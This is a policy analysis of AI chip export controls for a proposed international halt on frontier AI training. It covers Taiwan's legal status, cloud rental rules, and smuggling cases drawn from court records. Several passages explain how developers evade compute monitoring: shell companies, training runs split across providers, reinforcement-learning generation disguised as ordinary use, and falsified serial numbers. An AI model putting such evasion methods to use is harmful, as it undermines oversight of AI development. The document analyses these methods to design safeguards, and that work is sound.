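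The November 2026 rule removed the two transistor-count routes for designers with a base or ultimate parent in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to Lee, a reporter for South Korea's *Electronic Times*, the target is Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia that split a design into pieces below the limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 2026). But a Malaysian start-up with a harmless 20-billion-transistor chip for cars now also needs approval as a designer, or its foundry needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the same rule that Washington may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

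The presumption only classifies a chip, and the sale needs a licence only if a separate requirement covers it. The November rule ended the worldwide requirement for AI chips, so a shell company in a country off the licence list could still obtain them without a licence if the foundry failed to discover its Chinese owner. A supply condition would close this gap by requiring a licence for every foreign destination.

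A halt regime should keep these checks, because advanced chips pass through very few factories and a report from each would cover almost all production. But the American rules focus on who designed a chip, whereas a halt depends on where the finished chip goes. Without a check on destination, a designer in a member state could order chips in Taiwan and have them sent to a non-member. Foundries and packagers would therefore need to tell inspectors how many AI chips they finish and where they first send each batch, which inspectors could compare with the registers of declared facilities.

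### Taiwan's exposure

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. It could also blockade the island, which would be less risky than an invasion. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy, generates nearly half its electricity from gas, and stores only enough gas for about 11 days. Chip plants need constant power, so a blockade might shut them down before any invasion.

The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier and announced its largest package yet, worth about $11 billion, in December 2025. It also controls the American equipment that TSMC needs, and it decides each year whether TSMC's older plant in Nanjing, China, can receive more. Taipei would therefore find it very hard to refuse a supply condition that Washington supported, or to maintain one that Washington abandoned.

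Washington also wants chip production to move to the United States. In January 2026 the two sides agreed on trade terms under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and Taipei would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and offered chip tariff relief to companies that build American plants. A company can import 2.5 times a plant's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity after it opens. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 a month without the tariff at first but only 30,000 later, which gives it a reason to start another plant.

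In February the Supreme Court struck down the general tariffs, but the chip tariffs rest on a different law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said a broad chip tariff is coming, with an exemption for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. He has also spoken of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's vice premier called impossible.

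### Does chipmaking protect Taiwan?

In the 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, the journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. The argument is that an attack would cost everyone too much. China would lose chips that its own electronics industry needs, and the United States would have a strong economic reason to defend the island. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output.

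Sceptics reply that Beijing's claim is about territory and national unity. China shelled Taiwanese-held islands in the 1950s, decades before TSMC existed. Export controls have since cut Chinese companies off from TSMC's best AI chips, so China would now lose less by attacking. Chip plants in the United States likewise reduce American losses from an attack. Some also fear that Taiwan's factories make it a more attractive target. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own factories if China invaded.

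The sceptics have the stronger argument about motive, since China regards Taiwan as its own territory and may accept very large losses to get it. But chips could affect the timing, because leaders who expect shortages and sanctions have a reason to wait.

How a supply condition affected China's incentive to attack Taiwan would depend mostly on whether China joined the halt. As a member, China could buy AI chips from TSMC again, subject to monitoring, so it would have more to lose from a war. If it stayed out, it would lose what it still buys, which under a strict policy could include processors for phones and laptops. It would then have little more to lose by attacking, and the lithography machines in Taiwan would be worth more to it because nobody would sell it any.

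The halt would also make Taiwan somewhat less important to everyone. High-performance computing, which includes AI, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A cap on world output of AI chips would reduce that revenue, and Taiwan's government would want something in return, such as a guaranteed minimum volume of orders.

### How could Taiwan join?

In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and only about a dozen states now recognise Taiwan. The parties to a treaty are normally states, and the UN Secretary-General, who administers many treaties, would not accept Taiwan's signature.

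The regime would be unworkable without Taiwan. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft rule out sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-party states "or other entities". Taken literally, this rule would stop ASML from selling TSMC a lithography machine. Taiwan could be the regime's main supplier only if the text provided for it.

China could sign for Taiwan, as it claims the right to do, but it does not control TSMC's factories there and could not order anyone to open them to inspectors. Taipei would also reject any arrangement that sent its chip register through Beijing. The treaty should therefore bind each member only for the territory it administers.

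**The nuclear arrangement.** The government in Taipei ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, when most of the world still recognised it as the government of China. The IAEA expelled it in December 1971, but that same month signed an agreement with Taiwan and the United States under which inspections continue today. The IAEA calls its dealings with Taiwan non-governmental. After the United States switched recognition to Beijing in 1979, the Taiwan Relations Act kept existing agreements in force and let an unofficial body, the American Institute in Taiwan, handle relations.

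Nuclear inspections in Taiwan are the strongest precedent for inspecting a place that cannot join an agreement as a state, and China has tolerated them for half a century. But inspections alone did not end Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons programme. American pressure forced Taiwan to scale it back in the 1970s, and in 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut it down after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence. The United States could do this because Taiwan relied on it for security and nuclear fuel.

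A copy of the nuclear arrangement would work less well for chips. The United States would vouch for Taiwan while American companies were among the main ones being regulated, so China might not trust the reports. Taiwan would also have duties but no vote. O'Keefe expects allies in a chip regime to want procedures that check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", and Taiwan needs that protection more than any other supplier.

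Taiwan can take part in some international agreements without being recognized as a state. The World Trade Organization admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own foreign trade. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, three weeks after China. It can vote and bring disputes, including against China. Some fisheries treaties have similar provisions. The convention on tuna and other migratory fish in the western and central Pacific lets a "fishing entity" agree in writing to be bound by its rules, and Taiwan takes part as Chinese Taipei alongside China.

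Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol but phased out CFCs anyway, and the treaty lets members trade with non-members that comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exception, so its ban on buying Schedule 2 chemicals applies to Taiwanese companies even though Taipei has offered to follow the rules. A halt regime that also lacked this exception would cut off its own chip supply.

The WTO approach would suit a halt best, because Taiwan would get a vote as well as duties. The agreement could admit any customs territory that controls its own exports of AI chips, which would cover Taiwan without naming it or using the word "state". The founders would have to settle this before the treaty took effect, because under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China could probably block Taiwan's later admission. Under the same draft, TSMC could not equip any of its 13 new plants in Taiwan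 unless Beijing agreed. Taiwan could not safely accept that rule, so inspectors should decide whether to approve equipment for existing chip sites instead. Taiwan would also need the right to refuse individual inspectors, as states have under IAEA safeguards.

Beijing might still refuse. It accepted Taiwan's WTO membership when it wanted to join too, but since 2016 it has kept Taiwan out of World Health Organization meetings. Access to TSMC's chips would be a stronger reason to compromise than health policy. If Beijing did refuse, the nuclear arrangement would be the fallback.

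Taiwan's unusual legal position is not an obstacle under American law. The Taiwan Relations Act applies references to foreign countries in American law to Taiwan as well, and the foundry rule already lists Taiwan separately, alongside two groups of friendly countries. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act gives international cooperation as one purpose of its export controls, so Taiwan could apply the supply condition without being a treaty member.

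### If Taiwanese output stopped

An earthquake might close TSMC's plants for days or weeks. After the strong earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours. A blockade or war could last much longer.

The Institute for Progress estimated that American companies would produce 6.9 million B300-equivalents in 2026. If only the tenth of production that does not come from TSMC survived, their yearly output would fall to about 690,000. Huawei, whose chips now come mainly from SMIC, would still make its 62,000 to 160,000, so its share of new computing power would rise to between 8% and 19%. Chip plants in Arizona could reduce the loss once they had packaging there.

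Other foundries could not quickly fill the gap. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC's first 2 nm product, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Counterpoint Research says that Samsung still has to improve its yields to win advanced orders. A chip designer would also need to adapt each design to the other foundry's process, which usually takes a year or more. Building a new plant takes longer. TSMC's first in Arizona took more than three years from the start of construction to volume production.

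If suppliers could no longer deliver chips, a halt regime would immediately lose its inducement, because members had accepted inspections partly in return for them. Members would keep the chips they had, so hospitals and banks could carry on for a while, but any state that wanted to leave would have less to lose. The regime could prepare by holding a reserve of finished chips for essential services. That reserve would be a hazard, because 100,000 H100s could reach the drafts' 10^24 FLOP limit in about three hours, so inspectors should keep the chips sealed and unconnected, in several countries. The agreement could also set out in advance who gets the remaining production.

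A long stoppage would slow AI development too. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft discuss banning all production of new AI chips if inspectors could not monitor factories or prevent smuggling, and acknowledge that this would sacrifice useful applications. Losing Taiwan's chip production would have some of the same effect, but no one would have agreed to it and China's factories would still be running.

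If China captured the plants intact, it would hold the EUV machines that the supply condition was meant to deny it. It could not run them normally for long without foreign servicing and materials, but Chinese engineers could take them apart to copy them. If China were already a member, neither halt draft would automatically end its supply, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues it could veto any penalty. The agreement should say that factories seized by force automatically lose all supply and servicing, so that suppliers can act without a council vote.

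That rule would protect the equipment better than it would protect the halt, because the council Scher and colleagues propose can act only when the United States and China agree. A war over Taiwan could put the two countries on opposite sides.

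## Renting chips remotely: rules for cloud providers

Export controls restrict which countries a chip can be shipped to, but the person using it can be anywhere. A developer in a non-member state could open an account with a cloud provider in Malaysia, upload code and data, train a model on the provider's chips, and download the finished weights a few weeks later. The supply condition would have kept the chips out of the non-member state without preventing the training.

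The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, which they used remotely. The Singapore company Megaspeed supplies Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably rent inside the United States too, but prefer other countries because the American government can gather intelligence more easily within its own borders. If a halt regime rented chips to non-members under supervision, customers with something to hide would likewise look for an unsupervised provider.

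Until November 2026, the United States limited chip sales to China but not chip rentals. Chinese customers could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and licences for the older H200 reportedly allowed each customer at most 75,000. But they could rent any number of either, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out. Researchers know roughly how many chips China makes and imports, but not how much computing power it rents. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

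### What a banned training run would cost to rent

The training-time formula also gives the number of chip-hours in a run, which can be multiplied by the rental price to get its cost. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 690,000 H100-hours. Rental prices depend on the provider, the length of the contract and how scarce chips are. The table uses $2 to $4 per H100-hour, a common range in 2025, though the present shortage may have pushed prices higher.

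| Total FLOP | Rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Training above this needs approval | 6,900 | $14,000 | $28,000 |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models above this | 69,000 | $140,000 | $280,000 |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training above this | 690,000 | $1.4 million | $2.8 million |

Under the draft's faster assumption, every cost falls by 60%, and a run large enough to be banned would cost between $560,000 and $1.1 million.

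A thousand H100s would finish the largest run in the table in 29 days. Buying that many at the 2022 price would have cost $34 million. A developer who rented them would avoid that expense and have no chips for inspectors to find, so the provider's records might be the only evidence of the run.

DeepSeek calculated that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, but most governments and many start-ups could afford even several times as much. Cost will therefore not stop a non-member from renting enough chips to exceed the limit, so cloud providers have to prevent it.

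### How American law treated renting

The gap came from the legal meaning of "export". According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion in January 2009 that cloud computing was not subject to its export regulations, and it took the same position in 2014. A cloud customer received the results of calculations but no hardware, code or controlled technology, so in the bureau's view no export occurred.

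In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers. Providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and the accounts' ultimate owners, using details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

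The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers anonymously. The reports on AI training were based on President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would cost $140 million to $280 million at the prices above. A customer could have trained a model at fifty times the halt drafts' limit without triggering a report. Cloud companies objected to the cost and the loss of privacy, and warned that customers would move to foreign rivals. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back.

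The bureau's January 2026 terms also require Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to screen their remote users. This makes buyers police their own customers, which is a weak arrangement when the buyer's government wants those customers to succeed.

The House has passed a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, but it has not become law. The act would let the bureau control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network as it controls shipments. The bureau could then require a licence for the rental itself, including when a customer abroad rents chips in Virginia.

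### What triggers the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security could already attach conditions to licences for chips bound for foreign data centres, but Carnegie found that it had historically not used this power to restrict cloud computing. The November rule applies the same idea worldwide. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

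News reports have described the rule as a ban on Chinese companies renting large blocks of chips without a licence. In the text, the duty to get a licence falls on whoever ships the chips, or on the data centre's owner or operator if its use of them changes later. A licence is necessary when all of these are true:

1. The goods are AI chips or servers under 3A090 or 4A090. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not covered.
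2. Someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A change of use counts as a transfer.
3. They are for a data centre that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China or Russia, access to more than 12 million TPP. Indirect access counts.
4. The party making the transaction has "knowledge" of this. In export law, the word includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape by avoiding questions.

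If a data centre in Norway rents 700 H100s to Tencent, their combined TPP is about 11.1 million and the control does not apply. If Tencent rents another hundred, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. Splitting the order between two of the operator's sites would not avoid the licence requirement if they were "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm says industry should consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up computing power across sites.

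The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial for shipping the best chips directly to a Chinese company. Its rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains frontier models. A data centre serving it would therefore have to know what the chips were doing, and the rule gives ByteDance a reason to describe as much of its work as possible as recommendation.

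American companies also have an exemption, but from a different part of the rule. They can receive chips without the new country licence in Malaysia and the four other countries that the rule singles out for diversion, provided that the supplier files reports (monthly, according to Stan). An American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to knowingly rent more than the threshold to Alibaba. The remote-access control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported.

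ABC News reported that the rule took effect on 16 November, when the bureau released it, but the rule's text ties the effective date to publication, which came three days later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Exemption ends for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served covered customers above the threshold need a licence to continue |

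A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". That threat matters much less to a company that has all the chips it needs than to one that wants to keep buying them from Nvidia.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

On the day the rule took effect, Alibaba warned that it could disrupt some of the company's plans for data centres abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of Tencent's models.

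Suppliers and lenders reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the supply chain and capital markets as "putting the brakes on anything related to China". The firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks paused related loans.

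These signs come from the first two weeks, and Nvidia had also just stopped shipping H200s to China, so some of the disruption may have other causes. The companies also have reason to emphasise the damage because the bureau is still taking comments.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run them abroad. The rule's threshold makes this plausible, because a company can spread the work of answering users over many small, unconnected data centres far more easily than it can spread a training run. Washington wants China's training to slow, so it might count the shift as a success if Chinese chips are scarce enough to slow it. But the shift would weaken a halt that China had not joined, because training would move from countries that might admit inspectors to one that had not agreed to admit them.

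Losing access to rented chips would delay China but not stop it. If rented chips supplied a third of China's computing power and the total were doubling every year, losing them would set China back about seven months. The remaining two-thirds would still be thousands of times more than a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs.

### Choices for a halt regime

A halt regime could copy the November rule's structure, replacing the D:5 countries with non-members, but it would need a different threshold. A customer with 750 H100s would stay just under 12 million TPP and could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, more than nine times the drafts' limit. The rule measures only how many chips a customer has at one time, so a halt regime would also have to count how long the customer keeps them.

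Member states would have to decide whether cloud providers may rent chips to non-members under supervision, only up to a threshold, or not at all. Providers would have to check different things under each rule.

| Policy towards non-members | Identity and parent company | Total use | Kind of workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored rental | Enough to link accounts with the same owner | Added up across providers | Checked for every sizeable job |
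| Ban above a threshold | Ultimate owner of every customer renting more than a few chips | Decides whether the ban applies | Checked below the threshold if long rentals are allowed |
| Full ban | Ultimate owner of every customer | Not needed | Not needed |

Both halt drafts choose **monitored rental**. A provider can learn a lot about a job without reading the customer's data. In a large training run, hundreds of chips work at a steady load for weeks, exchange huge volumes of data at every step and regularly save copies of the weights. Chips that answer users' questions mostly work in small groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day.

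Shell companies matter least under this policy, because the check covers what the chips do, regardless of who pays for them. Splitting orders is a bigger problem, because a developer could spread one run over ten providers and each might see only a small job. Providers would therefore have to report large rentals to the regime's inspectors, who could look for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged data.

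Reinforcement learning would be harder to catch, because generating a model's attempts at tasks is the same work as running a finished model. A non-member could generate the attempts on rented chips in Spain, then use them to adjust the weights on its own small cluster at home. Inspectors in Spain would see only permitted use. They could ask a customer why it generated vast amounts of text that no users seemed to read, but the customer could invent a business to explain it.

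**A ban on rentals to non-members above a threshold** would be close to O'Keefe's suggestion of controls on large amounts of cloud capacity. The obvious threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, the most anyone could keep unmonitored under the draft by Scher and colleagues. But a non-member renting 16 H100s all year would get about 140,000 H100-hours, enough for 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is twice the limit on further training of existing models. So the provider would also need to check the workload or limit total hours.

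Limiting chip-hours alone would not work. On the faster assumption, a cap low enough to prevent unapproved training at 10^22 FLOP would be about 2,800 H100-hours. A hospital running a diagnostic model around the clock on 16 H100s would reach that cap about once a week.

The ban would also depend on knowing who the customer was. Twenty shell companies could each rent 16 H100s from one provider and together have 320, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days. The provider might notice that the accounts shared a bank or a payment date, or exchanged traffic. If each company used a different provider, no provider would see all the accounts. The remedy is a shared register where every provider records each customer's ultimate owner and chip-hours, and which totals the chip-hours for each owner. Slow connections between providers would also hinder a training run split among them, though less so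 as distributed training improves.

A full ban on rentals to non-members would spare providers from measuring use and judging workloads, and would put the most pressure on governments to join. But a provider would have to establish the nationality or ownership of every customer, even one renting a single chip for an afternoon. The ban would also fail wherever a company in a member state rented chips and secretly resold the time to non-members. Non-members that lost legal access would have more reason to buy smuggled chips or make their own.

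Non-members could still use AI under a full ban on renting them chips. A Brazilian hospital, for example, could pay a company in Spain to run an existing model for it, without controlling the chips. The company would know it was running its own approved model, so it could not accidentally host a training run. The notes to the MIRI drafts leave open the possibility of banning this access too. That would mostly hurt ordinary users, since answering a hospital's questions does little to help its government train a model.

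The most practical arrangement would combine the policies. Non-members could buy AI services from member companies without a special limit. They could also rent up to 16 H100-equivalents per ultimate owner, counted across all providers, with checks on the workload. Only members could rent more. Large customers in a non-member state would then have a reason to lobby their government to join, and inspectors would have far fewer jobs to examine than if anyone could rent any amount.

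### Providers in non-member states

None of these policies covers a data centre in a state outside the regime. If the United Arab Emirates stayed out, the 35,000 GB300 chips that G42 may buy could serve customers from any other non-member. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 20 hours.

Under the November rule, uncooperative providers risk losing future chip supplies. In a halt regime, providers in non-member states would already have lost theirs, so the threat would have no effect. Supplier states should therefore attach conditions to chips before the halt begins, while data centres still want to buy. A licence could require the operator to report large rentals and to switch the chips off if its country stayed outside the agreement. Enforcing these conditions against an unwilling government would be difficult, but a breach would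 at least be obvious.

Members would also need to apply these rules to their own companies wherever those companies operate. Otherwise an American cloud provider with chips in a non-member state could offer services there that it had to refuse at home.

### Objections from the industry

Cloud companies promise customers confidentiality, and many customers encrypt their data, so providers argue that they cannot police work they cannot see. Signals such as network traffic and power draw can distinguish training from ordinary use without anyone reading customers' data, though a careful customer could disguise some of these signals. Banks routinely have to check who owns the companies they serve, and although these checks are expensive and imperfect, they have not driven customers away.

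The burden on small customers depends on how much usage triggers the duties. A laboratory that rents eight H100s for a week uses 1,344 H100-hours, less than half the number needed for 10^22 FLOP, even on the faster assumption. If ownership checks began at 2,800 H100-hours, most short rentals would need none. A higher threshold would cost providers less but would miss runs that need inspectors' approval under the draft.

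The warning that customers will go elsewhere is more serious. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, favour some restrictions on China but expect badly designed remote-access laws to damage American interests. Chinese cloud companies could take over customers that American ones have to refuse, and would then have more money to spend on Chinese chips. This objection is much stronger against rules that the United States imposes alone than against a halt that includes China, under which Chinese providers would have to apply the same checks. If China stayed out, its providers could rent chips without supervision to every other non-member, limited only by how many chips they could get.

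Operators also complain that the rules change after they have built their data centres. Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres contestable, and under the opinions of 2009 and 2014, renting was outside the regulations. A halt would disrupt far more contracts than the November rule has. Its drafters could let existing rentals to non-members continue for a fixed period, such as 90 days, if the provider reported them at once and inspectors could monitor the chips in the meantime. A thousand chips can perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so 90 days without that supervision would be long enough for three banned runs.

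## Smuggling and diversion through third countries

A developer who cannot rent enough chips may try to buy smuggled ones. Smuggling is worse for a halt than renting, because rented chips stay in data centres, and inspectors can question the owners. American prosecutors say dealers have sent hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI servers to China in breach of export controls, mostly through South-East Asia. At least two of the accused have pleaded guilty.

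### How barred buyers get chips

Most schemes in court records are cases of diversion, which begin with a sale that looks legal. A company in a country that can buy AI chips orders servers and tells the manufacturer that it will use them in its own data centre. When the servers arrive, a freight company repacks them and sends them to China, while the manufacturer's records show only a sale to an ordinary customer.

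Other dealers buy chips inside the United States, where a sale needs no export licence, and then lie about where they are shipping them. In a New York case from December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that conspirators bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries and claimed the chips were for American customers or for countries to which exports need no licence.

Data-centre firms are harder to police than resellers. A firm in Malaysia might send its chips to China, or it might keep them and rent them to Chinese customers.

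There is less public evidence of diversion through the Gulf. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* names the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong among the key hubs for diversion, but the main prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 concern routes through South-East Asia.

### Charges and guilty pleas

The largest case involves servers from an American manufacturer that news reports identify as Super Micro, based in California. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors gave a minimum value only for the servers that went to China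 between late April and mid-May 2025, about $510 million, though news reports often give the $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods.

The defendants allegedly fooled the manufacturer's auditors by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes.

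Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the charges against Chang, who was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them, or against Liaw, who denies them (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

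On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company near Los Angeles, for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and two Malaysia-based shipping companies paid Lui's firm more than $176 million.

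In a Florida case, the U.S. Department of Justice says a group exported 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025 and received more than $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped two further shipments. According to Justice Department charges reported by 3DTested, three other defendants tried to buy more than 1,000 servers while acting as a front for customers in China.

Singapore also charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026, partly for allegedly lying about who would use servers. In the original case, servers went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and the Singaporean government said it did not know their final destination (Fortune, 2025). Lawyers for one defendant and the companies said in July 2026 that their clients would contest all the charges (Singapore Law Watch).

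| Case | Quantity or value | What a court has established |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | Sun's guilty plea |
| Greg Lui, October 2026 | More than $300 million | Nothing yet |
| Alan Hsu, Texas, 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly so | Guilty pleas by Hsu and Hsu's company |
| Florida group, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Charges only, when announced |
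| Attempted purchase, March 2026 | More than 1,000 servers, worth over $170 million | Charges only, when announced |
| Singapore server cases, from February 2025 | About $390 million in the original case | Nothing yet, and some defendants contest the charges |

### Megaspeed

In 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, for possible export violations, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents inspected the company that month alongside Singaporean police, and the Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation.

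In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. The bureau will presume denial of any licence to supply them. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that a diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

Singapore's inquiry shows how hard that is to prove. The servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market. To learn whether they had then gone elsewhere, police needed records from the United States and from the places where the servers might have ended up. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) says that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to American authorities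 since July 2025 had produced little.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The company says its business is lawful and that it is reviewing its chip export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

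### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In June 2025 its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied heavily on news reports about smugglers, their customers and sellers offering banned chips in China, and had to judge how much of the trade those reports missed.

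Court documents allow a rough estimate of how many chips were involved. Prosecutors say that Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, and with the usual eight chips per server, the whole Lui case would involve about 8,500 chips, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case about 14,500, and the full $2.5 billion about 71,000. Servers with newer chips cost more, so the real numbers may be lower.

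If these allegations are true, a single network moved more than 10,000 chips in a few weeks, so the bottom of the CNAS range is too low, at least for 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. At $280,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, $1 billion would buy 16,000 to 29,000 chips.

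CSIS cites a much larger figure of more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips sold through grey markets since 2022. That figure is a poor measure of smuggling because downgraded chips such as the H800 and H20 were legal to sell in China for much of that time.

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody records where chips go after the first sale. Invoices don't reliably show where chips are delivered, either. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but chips shipped there brought in less than 1% of its revenue, according to a Singaporean official whom Fortune cited in March 2025. Many of those buyers presumably had the chips delivered to data centres in other countries, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling, but such a large legitimate trade makes smuggling harder to detect. A chip that passes through three resellers can also appear in three news reports, and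 investigators learn mostly about schemes that failed.

### What governments have done

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company now needs a licence to resell its servers to another company in Malaysia.

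Under this rule, officials could have asked, before any servers left, where the South-East Asian company in the Super Micro case planned to install $2.5 billion of them. But an applicant can lie to officials as easily as to a manufacturer. The rule also does little to stop dealers who buy chips inside the United States and falsify the export papers, and smugglers can move to countries that are not on the list. A supply condition would require a licence for every foreign destination, but that would close only the gap left by unlisted countries.

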